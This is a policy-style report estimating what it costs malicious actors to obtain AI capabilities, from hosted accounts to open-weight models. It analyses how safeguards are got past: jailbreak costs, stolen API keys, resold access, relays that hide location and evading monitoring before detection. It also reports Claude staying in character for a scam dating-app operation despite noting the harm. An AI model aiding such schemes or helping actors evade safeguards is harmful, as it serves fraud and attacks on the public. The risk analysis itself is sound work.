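# What it costs a malicious actor to obtain AI capabilities, from a free account to a frontier training run

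## Who the actors are, what they seek and how cost is counted

Large AI models write text, translate, find flaws in software and answer technical questions, often about as well as a trained specialist. Most people use them for ordinary reasons, but a few want to defraud strangers, break into computer networks, flood a social network with propaganda or build a weapon. They might rent, copy, steal or make a model to do so. How much AI capability can such a person, group or state get for a given sum, and what stops them from getting more? The sums range from nothing, for a free account, to about $100 billion, which only a large state or one of the richest companies could commit.

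The cost of obtaining AI capabilities depends heavily on who is spending, and people who assess these risks often leave that vague. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, surveyed the published safety policies of twelve companies that build frontier models, meaning models among the most capable of their time. One policy described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others used only labels such as "terrorists" or "well-resourced", and several described no actor at all.

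### Weights, tokens and FLOP

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's input. Developers produce the weights by training, in which computers adjust the numbers over an enormous quantity of text until the model answers well. Running the finished model is called inference. Training is a one-off expense, while inference costs a little every time, so anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it.

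Providers usually price inference by the token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, puts a short social media post at about 40 tokens. According to Zhang, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI charged $3 per million output tokens for its model Kimi K2.5 in April 2026, so a dollar bought enough output for about 8,000 such posts. Anthropic's Claude subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month that month.

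The usual measure of a training run is its FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25, so developers link thousands of them. Regulators use the total as a rough sign of capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set reporting thresholds at 10^26 (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Toh and Jain warn that the link between FLOP and capability changes as training methods improve.

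Whoever holds a model's weights controls how it is used. A hosted model runs on the machines of its developer or a cloud provider, and users reach it through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). The provider can watch for abuse, limit each customer's use, close accounts, update the safeguards (anything that stops or detects misuse, from trained refusals to identity checks) and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, the developer has none of these controls over downloaded copies, as Toh and Jain set out. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that people can run such a copy on their own computer or on rented machines, which keeps their data private and, for the same reason, makes misuse harder to monitor.

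### The routes

Renting time on a hosted model is the simplest way to get capability. An actor can also download an open-weight model and, if it does not behave as they want, fine-tune it by training it further on a comparatively small amount of data. Either kind of model can run as an agent, in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, which lets the actor pay for longer and repeated attempts at a multi-step task. Distillation trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. An actor with enough chips, data and engineers can train a model from scratch. An actor who steals a developer's weights gets the finished model without paying to train it.

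Each route has a bottleneck, the input without which an actor cannot proceed even with money left. It may be chips, skilled engineers or an account that the provider has not yet closed.

### Four kinds of actor

A lone person usually has little to spend. Zhang draws on an analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. Some attacks cost almost nothing, such as the 2010 stabbing of the British MP Stephen Timms, which cost at most about $75. But budget alone can understate what a lone person is able to do. One of Zhang's invented profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher who has under $1,000 but has several months to spare and access to a university laboratory.

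Zhang describes a small criminal group as five people with informal leadership, rented infrastructure and between $50,000 and $1 million. The group wants quick returns, so its time horizon is at most a week. Successful gangs grow beyond this profile, and Zhang places the Conti ransomware group's campaigns in the $1 million to $10 million band.

Large organisations and companies can divide labour and carry on when individuals leave. The Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda firm, had about 600 employees and an estimated budget of $10 million in 2014, according to press reports collected by Musser. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo underground in 1995, spent roughly $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme, by Zhang's figures.

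States can spend far more than this. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, ranked cyber attackers in six tiers in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013). Attackers in the top two tiers can invest billions of dollars and years of work to create weaknesses in otherwise well-protected systems, according to a summary in Security Affairs, *US nation’s military considered unprepared for a cyber-conflict*. States also buy from the other kinds of actor. Musser cites public contracts suggesting that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020.

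How much exposure each actor can bear is harder to document. Zhang grades actors on technical skill, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time, but not on exposure, so the rest of this paragraph is judgement. A lone attacker may not care about capture afterwards, but discovery beforehand ends the plot because no colleague can take over. A criminal group can treat closed accounts as a business expense, but not arrests. A company with offices, bank accounts and customers has the most for a court to seize and probably tolerates exposure least. A state can deny involvement and shelter its staff from prosecution, but it still has reason to hide its methods and to fear sanctions.

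Developers have concentrated on the weaker end of this range. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reviewed its members' thresholds for cyber risk and found that most are based on whether a model helps people with limited expertise or can carry out an attack on its own. The frameworks generally do not cover what skilled and well-funded attackers would gain, although the Forum concedes that those attackers may be able to do the most harm.

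### Five budget tiers

The five tiers below are original to this report. Each is defined by the most an actor can spend in total, and from tier 2 upward each limit is a hundred times the one below it. Zhang's financial bands are the closest published counterpart.

| Tier | Budget | Corresponding bands in Zhang | Past operations at that cost, from Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to $1,000 | Minimal (under $1,000) | Stabbing of Stephen Timms, 2010 |
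| 2 | $1,000 to $100,000 | Low ($1,000 to $50,000) and the bottom of Moderate | Attempted train bombing in Germany, 2006; attempted airliner bombing, 2009 |
| 3 | $100,000 to $10 million | Rest of Moderate (to $1 million) and High ($1 million to $10 million) | 11 September attacks, about $900,000; Conti ransomware campaigns |
| 4 | $10 million to $1 billion | Substantial (over $10 million) | Aum Shinrikyo's sarin programme |
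| 5 | $1 billion to $100 billion | Substantial | None given |

The two schemes differ most in their top bands because they serve different purposes. Zhang looked for natural clusters in what attackers have spent, then checked them against prices for computing, laboratories and cyber tools. Records of expensive operations are scarce, and Zhang calls the top band a preliminary attempt. A single band above $10 million is acceptable for classifying terrorism, but for AI it would group a modest training run with a frontier programme costing a thousand times as much.

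Toh and Jain grade access rather than money. They propose three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work, with stricter identity checks and logging as capability rises. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND sort attackers into five classes by staff, skill, time and budget. These classes apply mainly to the theft of model weights.

### Full cost, marginal cost and the costs off the price list

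An actor who wanted to build a model as good as the best of 2023 from scratch had to pay the full cost of developing it. 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with one of the RAND researchers, quotes estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, excluding much of the spending on talent and infrastructure. Someone who already had the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

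The second figure is the marginal cost, which is what an actor pays on top of work that others have already done. It is the relevant figure for nearly all actors in tiers 1 to 3, because someone else has trained the model and either rents it out or gives it away. The full cost matters when an actor wants a capability that nobody will sell or publish and that the actor cannot steal.

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) argue in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* that a lower marginal cost brings in more actors. Some people who want to carry out an attack hold back because it would cost them slightly more than they expect to gain. Cheaper fine-tuning lowers that cost, so the attack becomes worthwhile for some of them even though their motives have not changed. Cheap models also help police and defenders, but Chan and colleagues judge that the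 net effect favours the attacker. They offer no measurements to support this argument, and they concede that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for their own example, chemical weapons.

A model's list price leaves out much of the cost of using it. Using job advertisements and press reports on Russian propaganda operations, Musser estimated that writers earned between $1.41 and $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, which comes to about 44 cents a post. Generating the text of a post with a model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents at 2023 prices. The total saving was much smaller than the difference between these figures, because people still had to write the prompts and check the results. Labour made up most of the cost, and varying the price of inference across its whole range barely changed any of Musser's estimates.

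Concealment also adds labour costs. Musser assumed that each time a provider detected a propagandist and cut off access, regaining it took half an hour to two hours of a worker's time, worth $6.84 on average. Inference for several hundred posts costs as much. His model excludes the cost of maintaining a network of fake accounts, which is often higher than the cost of writing the content.

Delay also matters, because every extra week gives the authorities another chance to notice. Zhang reports that in American terrorism cases with usable dates, one plot in five took ten days or less to plan and 98% were over within three years. The price of a given capability keeps falling, so waiting saves money, but a patient state can take advantage of that far more easily than a group that needs income this month.

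### Access and the ability to do harm

An actor who buys access to a capable model may still be unable to hurt anyone with it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and its height represents how difficult the harm is to carry out, not how much damage it would do. The ladder is everything the actor can use to get over the gate, such as money, expertise, materials, staff and a means of distribution. AI supplies some of the rungs. A model can explain uranium enrichment to a novice, but without centrifuges or uranium the novice is barely closer to a bomb. A state with a civilian nuclear industry may have been missing only what the model provides.

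The standard word for this contribution is uplift, which means how much more an actor achieves with AI than with the best alternative. A model that gives perfect answers provides no uplift to someone who could have found them in a textbook just as quickly. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group access to models, withholding it from a similar group and comparing the results. In a trial from March 2026 that Zhang describes, novices with several frontier models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search.

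Such a figure applies only to the participants and task tested. Experts would have started from a higher baseline, and better written answers need not mean better laboratory work. Musheno cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants in which models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to completing a multi-stage task. Zhang's complaint about the field follows from this, because two laboratories that assume different actors measure uplift from different starting points, and their results cannot be compared even when both report on the same risk.

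### What a route costs on average

A small formula helps in comparing routes. Suppose that an actor pays a fixed cost F once to set a route up, then a cost c for every try, and that each try succeeds with probability p. Call the expected number of tries T. The actor always makes one try, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start, so T = 1 + (1 − p)T, which gives T = 1/p. Therefore:

expected cost = F + c/p

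In an invented example, a hosted model costs nothing to set up and each try costs $50, mostly for somebody's time, but safeguards stop 99 tries in 100. The expected cost of a first success is 50/0.01 = $5,000. An open-weight model costs $3,000 to prepare, but each $50 try then works half the time, so the expected cost is 3,000 + 50/0.5 = $3,100. An actor who cares only about expected cost would choose the open-weight model.

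The option of switching to another route limits how much safeguards can add to the actor's costs. Suppose that without safeguards the hosted model would also have worked half the time, for an expected cost of $100. Safeguards that cut p to 0.01 raise the expected cost of that route by $4,900, but the actor's expected cost rises by only $3,000, because the other route costs $3,100. The two routes cost the same when p is about 0.016, so reducing p further adds nothing to what this actor pays unless the other route also becomes more expensive. The safeguards still make a difference, since the cheapest way to succeed now costs, on average, more than a tier 1 budget.

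Musser's model of propaganda has the same structure with more detail. The propagandist compares human writers, a monitored hosted model and an open model, and takes the cheapest. For n usable posts the two kinds of model cost:

- hosted: (n/p₁) × (labour + inference + λP)
- open: (n/p₂) × (labour + inference) + F

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of output that each model gets right, λ is the chance that the provider detects any one output, and P is the cost of recovering from detection. If human writers were the only alternative, good monitoring could add between just under $1 million and about $3.5 million to the cost of a campaign of ten million posts. If an open model 90% as reliable as the hosted one were available, monitoring could add less than $250,000. The dollar amounts date from 2023, and several inputs are guesses over wide ranges. The conclusion that an open model limits how much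 monitoring can add depends much less on these numbers.

Larger campaigns also favor the open model. An actor who needs n successes pays F once and c/p for each success, so in the invented example ten successes cost $50,000 with the hosted model and $4,000 with the open one. Musser estimates that a fine-tuned open model costing $600 to prepare becomes cheaper than an equally reliable hosted model with a 0.1% chance of detection per output once a campaign exceeds about 130,000 posts (95% interval 38,000 to 420,000).

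The formula assumes the actor can keep trying until they succeed. Someone with $1,000 cannot pay the $3,000 entry fee and can afford only 20 tries on the hosted model, which gives an 18% chance of success. The formula also gives only an average, and some actors will spend much more. If one try in a hundred succeeds, about one actor in twenty will still have nothing after 298 tries and $14,900.

The formula also assumes that tries are independent and have the same chance of success. If a safeguard blocks a certain kind of request every time, no amount of spending on repeated tries will get through. An actor who learns from failures will pay less than the formula predicts.

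This model leaves out the risk of arrest, which makes routes that need many tries look better than they are. If every try carries a 1% chance of ending the operation, an actor whose tries succeed 1% of the time has an even chance of being stopped before succeeding. An actor whose tries succeed half the time has a 98% chance of succeeding first. For anyone who fears prison, the gap between the two routes is therefore much wider than the difference between $5,000 and $3,100.

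Actors do not always look for the cheapest route. Musser recalls that analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes in the 2010s, but fabricated images remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed, and became common only once easy-to-use image generators appeared. He takes this as a sign that convenience may matter more to propagandists than capability. If so, some will keep using a familiar hosted model long after an open one has become cheaper.

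## Hosted models: cheap access, and the safeguards that raise its price

### What an account buys

For most actors, a hosted model is the cheapest way to get strong capability. Providers charge separately for input tokens (what the user sends) and output tokens (what the model writes). The table gives prices per million tokens at the end of 2026. All but the last come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the developers' own announcements. The price of GPT-6 Luna, a small model OpenAI released in September, comes from Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

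| Model | Developer | Input | Output | Output tokens for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $8 | $40 | 25 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | $8 | $40 | 25 million |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (from December) | Google | $4 | $20 | 50 million |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | $2 | $10 | 100 million |
| Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | $1.50 | $4.50 | 222 million |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | $0.10 | $0.50 | 2 billion |

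Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb that a token is about three quarters of an English word. At that rate, $1,000, the full tier 1 budget, buys almost 19 million words from one of the two most expensive models, ignoring the cost of input. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 1,250 hours to read them. Anthropic also calculates that a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5, an earlier and cheaper model, costs 70.5 cents. The same session would cost $1.08 at Fable 5.2's rates, so the budget covers more than 900 of them.

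Light users pay even less. The Claude subscription that Zhang recorded in April 2026 cost $20 a month, and Google has a free tier for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, one of its cheaper models. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in July, about a month after announcing the model (Woolf, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*).

Cost starts to matter when an operation needs millions of messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a China-based studio that built a network of fake dating apps. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. If we guess that each message took 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens, they would have cost about $5,300 in total at the list price of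 Claude Haiku 4.5. That is a tier 2 expense, and a small one for a business with at least 25,000 targets. Long agent runs and distillation can cost far more.

### The safeguards, in the order a request meets them

List prices apply only to customers the provider is willing to serve. Anyone else has to hide whatever would make the provider refuse them, and for a malicious actor, the cost of hiding it is the real price of a hosted model.

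The first safeguards are checks on identity and location. A paying customer needs a means of payment, which can usually be traced to a person, and Anthropic does not serve some regions. Determined users get past both checks. In the biology cases that Anthropic describes, researchers in unsupported regions reached Claude through relays and accounts that hid their location. The regional rule still gave Anthropic grounds to act when the content of the requests did not. Two researchers on state-supported programmes were redesigning toxins for what looked like largely therapeutic purposes, and Anthropic's filters let most of their requests through by design. Anthropic banned both researchers in May 2026 for evading the regional rule.

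The request then reaches the model, which its developer has trained to refuse some kinds of help. A Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would target them. Claude refused, and the propagandist used claims from anonymous sources instead. Refusals work less well when the harm happens outside the conversation. The dating-app studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange showed that the customer believed the other person was real. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, including a few where it had noted the harm in its reasoning.

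Classifiers are separate programs that read the request, the answer or both, and can stop an exchange that the model itself would have allowed. Some send the request to another model instead of blocking it. According to Finout, a software vendor, when Claude Fable 5's cyber, biology or distillation classifiers flagged a request, it went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. On its most capable models, Anthropic also blocks requests for ransomware or mass data theft as they arrive, and sends security professionals with borderline needs through a verification programme (Guru, Moix and Klein, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, 2026).

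The best evidence that classifiers limit what an actor gets is the case of a researcher who spent several weeks planning risky bird flu experiments with Claude. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models robustly blocked such work, so the researcher did all of it with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic judges that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The company is assessing its own safeguards, but its judgment fits what is known of those models.

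Classifiers do worse on requests with both good and bad uses. Another customer had Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting an entire grant application on how a family of viruses evades the immune system. The safeguards didn't block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. A stricter filter would have blocked the application, but also a good deal of legitimate medical work, and developers are under commercial pressure to loosen filters. TecAdmin reports that Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 partly by claiming that it blocks legitimate requests about 55% less often than its predecessor.

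Providers monitor across conversations to find harm that is hard to see in a single message. One actor used Claude to buy goods for Russian defence customers. The requests for quotes and lists of suppliers looked mundane one at a time, but the actor's briefings to a director openly described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Such searches need records, and some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no content. A platform serving virologists used one of these agreements to hide what its users were asking. Outsiders sometimes supply information that the records lack, as when a tip from an investigative group led Anthropic to the propagandist in the Central African Republic.

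When monitoring finds misuse, the provider usually bans the account. Anthropic banned the operator of the virologists' platform in May 2026, and he was back within days. But the safeguards meant he also had to write software to send his users' most important questions, the sensitive ones, to more permissive models from other companies. A ban also comes too late to stop anything the actor has already built. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so closing his account had no effect on it.

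Beyond all these layers, developers withhold their strongest capabilities from general sale, which works differently enough to need its own discussion below.

### What a jailbreak costs, and who pays for it

An actor who cannot get an answer by asking may look for a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports what an attacker would have to spend to make each of four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical test conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts.

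"Held" means that FAR.AI's testers did not find a reliable jailbreak with the effort they made. A state with a hundred times their budget might find one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since July, so the individual results will soon be out of date. The gap between developers is more informative. An actor who would be equally happy with any of the four models pays less than $300, however much the other two developers spend on safeguards. Those safeguards still protect any capabilities in which the two developers' models are ahead of the rest. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that at least one developer already runs, which suggests that the weaker safeguards reflect priorities more than missing technology.

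A jailbreak is a piece of knowledge, so once one person finds it, any number of people can use it. In the formula from the previous section, finding it is part of the fixed cost F, and having it raises p, the chance that a try succeeds. In that section's invented example, each try on the hosted model costs $50 and safeguards stop 99 in 100, so the expected cost of a success is $5,000. Suppose a specialist spends $20,000 of working time finding a jailbreak that lets half of all tries through. The specialist saves money only if they need at least five successes. For a stranger who gets a copy free, the expected cost of a success drops from $5,000 to $100, which brings it within a tier 1 budget.

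A shared jailbreak gives attackers cheap access until the provider fixes it. Because every customer uses the provider's own copy of the model, one fix ends that cheap access for everyone at once. Sharing also makes the provider more likely to discover the jailbreak, since more users produce more suspicious traffic and one of them may be a researcher. An actor who paid for a jailbreak therefore has a reason to keep it private, while shared ones are likely to stop working. If a provider takes a month to fix a widely shared jailbreak, most attackers can bypass its safeguards at almost no cost during that month.

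The Frontier Model Forum is trying to standardise how developers judge such flaws. Its draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers cyber misuse and is open for comment until 21 December 2026, scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four criteria: the capability it adds, how many kinds of misuse it covers, and how easy it is to deploy and to discover. Added capability counts most. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* in Tom's Hardware, a jailbreak scores zero for capability if the attacker could do as well with existing tools, and three if it makes the model about as capable as it would be with no safeguards. Because the comparison is with the alternatives available at the time, a jailbreak's score can fall as those alternatives improve.

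### What banned accounts show

The largest published sample of misuse comes from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and obtained 13,873 observations by matching the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of these 832 people (67.3%) used AI for preparation, such as writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which is moving from one machine to others inside a network they had already entered.

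Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the actor, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. They added the ratings because multiplying them would give zero to someone who had written working malware but not yet used it. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack would succeed. Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%. The use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

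It is hard to say how much of that rise is real. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of it. They also chose accounts on which they had enough detail to identify the techniques, so a change in what investigators record could shift the shares. They write that more actors are using AI for cyber operations, which may well be true, but shares of a selected sample cannot establish it. The shift toward work inside compromised networks is better supported, because the individual techniques changed in the same direction as the overall score.

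The least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Skill is expensive to hire and slow to acquire, so a $20 subscription that narrows the gap is worth much more than $20 to a novice. However, the data only cover what people asked for and got from Claude, so an account that tried 16 techniques may have failed at most of them.

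Data on banned accounts leaves out the actors Anthropic did not catch, who are probably more careful. In discussing biology, Anthropic observes that actors who openly state malicious aims are usually unsophisticated, since better ones hide their purpose behind plausible work. The data also leaves out other companies' services and models that people run themselves. If safeguards on Claude improve and attackers move elsewhere, Anthropic's figures will improve even though misuse worldwide may not fall. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel it found, so they are examples of what is possible and can't be used to estimate how common such misuse is.

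### Stolen keys and resold access

Software that uses a hosted model identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters tied to the customer who pays the bill. Companies often expose these keys by accident, and criminals look for them. Anthropic lists three things a thief gains: something to sell, computing at someone else's expense, and cover, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. The cover is probably worth more than the free access, since it defeats the identity check and mixes hostile requests with a real customer's traffic, making them harder to detect.

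In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and breaching at least 14. In a separate extortion case, criminals used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic reports that in every instance the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not breach its own systems. Preventing this kind of access therefore depends on thousands of companies that may not think of themselves as guarding anything dangerous.

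Many buyers of illicit access rely on others to steal it. Brokers sell keys and logged-in sessions to resellers, who replace each one when it runs out or its owner cancels it. One such relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Actors can also use the same fraudulent accounts for distillation on a far larger scale. An actor in tier 1 or 2 can pay a reseller to handle the work of avoiding detection.

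A buyer of illicit access has no way to complain about poor service. Anthropic found one group that advertised cheap Claude access, sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole the customers' login details to sell to other resellers. Such fraud raises the effective price of illicit access and exposes the buyer's plans to a stranger. A lone person planning violence has more reason to fear that exposure than a spammer does.

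### Staying undetected for long enough

With prices this low and replacement accounts on sale, the main constraint on most uses of a hosted model is the time available before detection. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has a 5% chance each day of detecting a given actor. A one-day job has a 95% chance of finishing before detection, while a 30-day job has a chance of 0.95^30, or about 21%. If the provider doubles its daily detection rate to 10%, the one-day job still has a 90% chance, but the 30-day job's chance falls to about 4%. Better monitoring is therefore most effective against long projects. The hour-long grant application was finished before anyone was likely to look at it, and Anthropic reports computer intrusions that went from first access to large-scale theft within hours.

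A banned actor who has saved their work can continue it from another account, so each ban causes a delay and the expense of new access, much as Musser assumed. Providers can increase both by linking the new account to the old one, which is why Anthropic says it turns what it learns from each case into new detection measures. Only safeguards that act on the request itself, such as refusals and classifiers, work soon enough to stop short jobs.

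### The capabilities that are not for sale

Some capabilities are unavailable even to an actor who avoids detection. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic gave defenders access first, through Project Glasswing, rather than putting the model on general sale. Anthropic says it later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

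By November the public could buy Fable 5.2, which TecAdmin reports is the same model as Claude Mythos 5.2 but with more safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Both are priced at $8 and $40 per million tokens. Anthropic reserves Mythos for organisations that pass its verification programmes and for business customers who use it through a security product, so other buyers cannot get it by paying more.

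OpenAI similarly limits GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to approved security customers. In testing, the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The general-purpose Astra models are sold more widely, with safeguards against helping in attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured what those safeguards prevent.

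With the safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed the institute's hardest test, a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post reported in *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. The network had no human defenders, so the result does not show how the models would do against a company with people defending its network, but the institute regards it as a minimum measure of what they can do.

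A Russian-speaking criminal group that used to rob hotel-booking and payment companies attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated aim was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic reports that the group tried more than a dozen approaches and that all of them failed. Anthropic also found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers, apart from one case of distillation.

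That record is encouraging but short, and it includes only what Anthropic detected. Access could also leak from each newly approved organisation, and the group had already taken working keys for ordinary models from one AI company's systems. An actor who wants the withheld capabilities must pose as a legitimate security firm, break into one, steal the weights, or wait until someone releases a comparable model without the restrictions.

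## Open-weight models: running them and fine-tuning them

### What the developer gives up

An actor who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards can turn to an open-weight model. There is no account to close and nobody monitors the requests, so most of the previous section doesn't apply. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, and the user can remove these with further training.

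Publishing weights is also irreversible. The developer can publish a corrected version of a flawed model, but anyone who saved the old one can keep using it. Licences do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, reports that Chinese military users allegedly ignored Meta's ban on military use of its open models.

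Some of these freedoms depend on where the model runs, and complete privacy requires the actor's own hardware. An actor who rents machines still has an account with a cloud company and leaves a payment trail, although the company usually cannot see what the machines are doing. Other companies run open models themselves and sell access by the token, which is convenient but means a provider can again monitor requests.

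### What it costs to run one

The first question about hardware is whether the weights fit in its memory. Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up the weights, so the arithmetic is short:

memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes. Users can make the model much smaller by rounding each parameter to one byte or half a byte, which is called quantisation, but the model loses some quality. The table applies the formula to five open models and to a round figure of one trillion parameters. The parameter counts for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, two of the largest, come from *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), a Microsoft paper on defending open weights.

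| Model | Parameters | Two bytes each | One byte | Half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1,506 GB | 753 GB | 377 GB |
| A round trillion | 1,000 billion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 billion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

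The conversation itself takes up more memory, so the machine needs some room to spare.

At half a byte per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 3.5 GB and fits easily on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Its speed depends mainly on how fast the laptop can read that memory, because a simple model like this reads all of its weights for every token it writes. At 100 GB a second, it can write at most about 28 tokens a second, or nearly 2.5 million a day, and the electricity costs well under a dollar. OpenAI's hosted GPT-6 Luna would write the same amount for about $1.25 and is almost certainly a better model, so an actor who runs a small model at home does it more for privacy than to save money.

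A model with a trillion parameters needs a data-centre server. A standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 GB of memory, or 141 GB per chip. That fits the model at one byte per parameter and leaves 128 GB for conversations. Rental prices vary by supplier and month, but at an assumed $3 per chip per hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about $17,300 for 30 days, which is a tier 2 expense. A tier 1 budget pays for about 41 hours. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on one such server even at half a byte per parameter, so it needs two, at about $34,600 a month. Buying one server for, say, $300,000 would take a tier 3 budget and would match the cost of renting after about 17 months of continuous use, ignoring electricity.

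The renter pays these prices whether or not the server is busy. Someone with a few hundred questions would pay far less on a hosted service, where many customers share each machine. Renting a whole server makes sense for an actor who has enough work to fill it, or who can't let a provider see the requests.

Fine-tuning a model takes more memory than running it, because the computer must also track how the parameters should change. Chan and colleagues cite a 2023 method that cut this memory requirement fifteen-fold, partly by adjusting only a small set of added parameters.

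### Small models and the campaigns they could run

Small models improve every year, so a capability that once needed a server may later run on a laptop. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a paper by a RAND researcher, measured this trend using test results for more than 5,000 open models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Each model's score was its average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each score and date, Puri took all the models that had beaten that score and recorded their 25th-percentile size, so that one outlier could not set the trend. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

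The figure is "more than 10X" in the abstract and "as much as 10X" in the conclusion, so "about tenfold" seems the safest reading. A score of 35% was also well below the list's best score of 52%. The paper is dated January 2026, but several of its web references were accessed in May 2025, so the year it measured probably ended around then. Puri also acknowledges that some developers may tune their models to do well on such tests. I still trust the direction of the trend because it appeared at every score level, but one middling score isn't enough to establish how fast models with frontier ability are shrinking.

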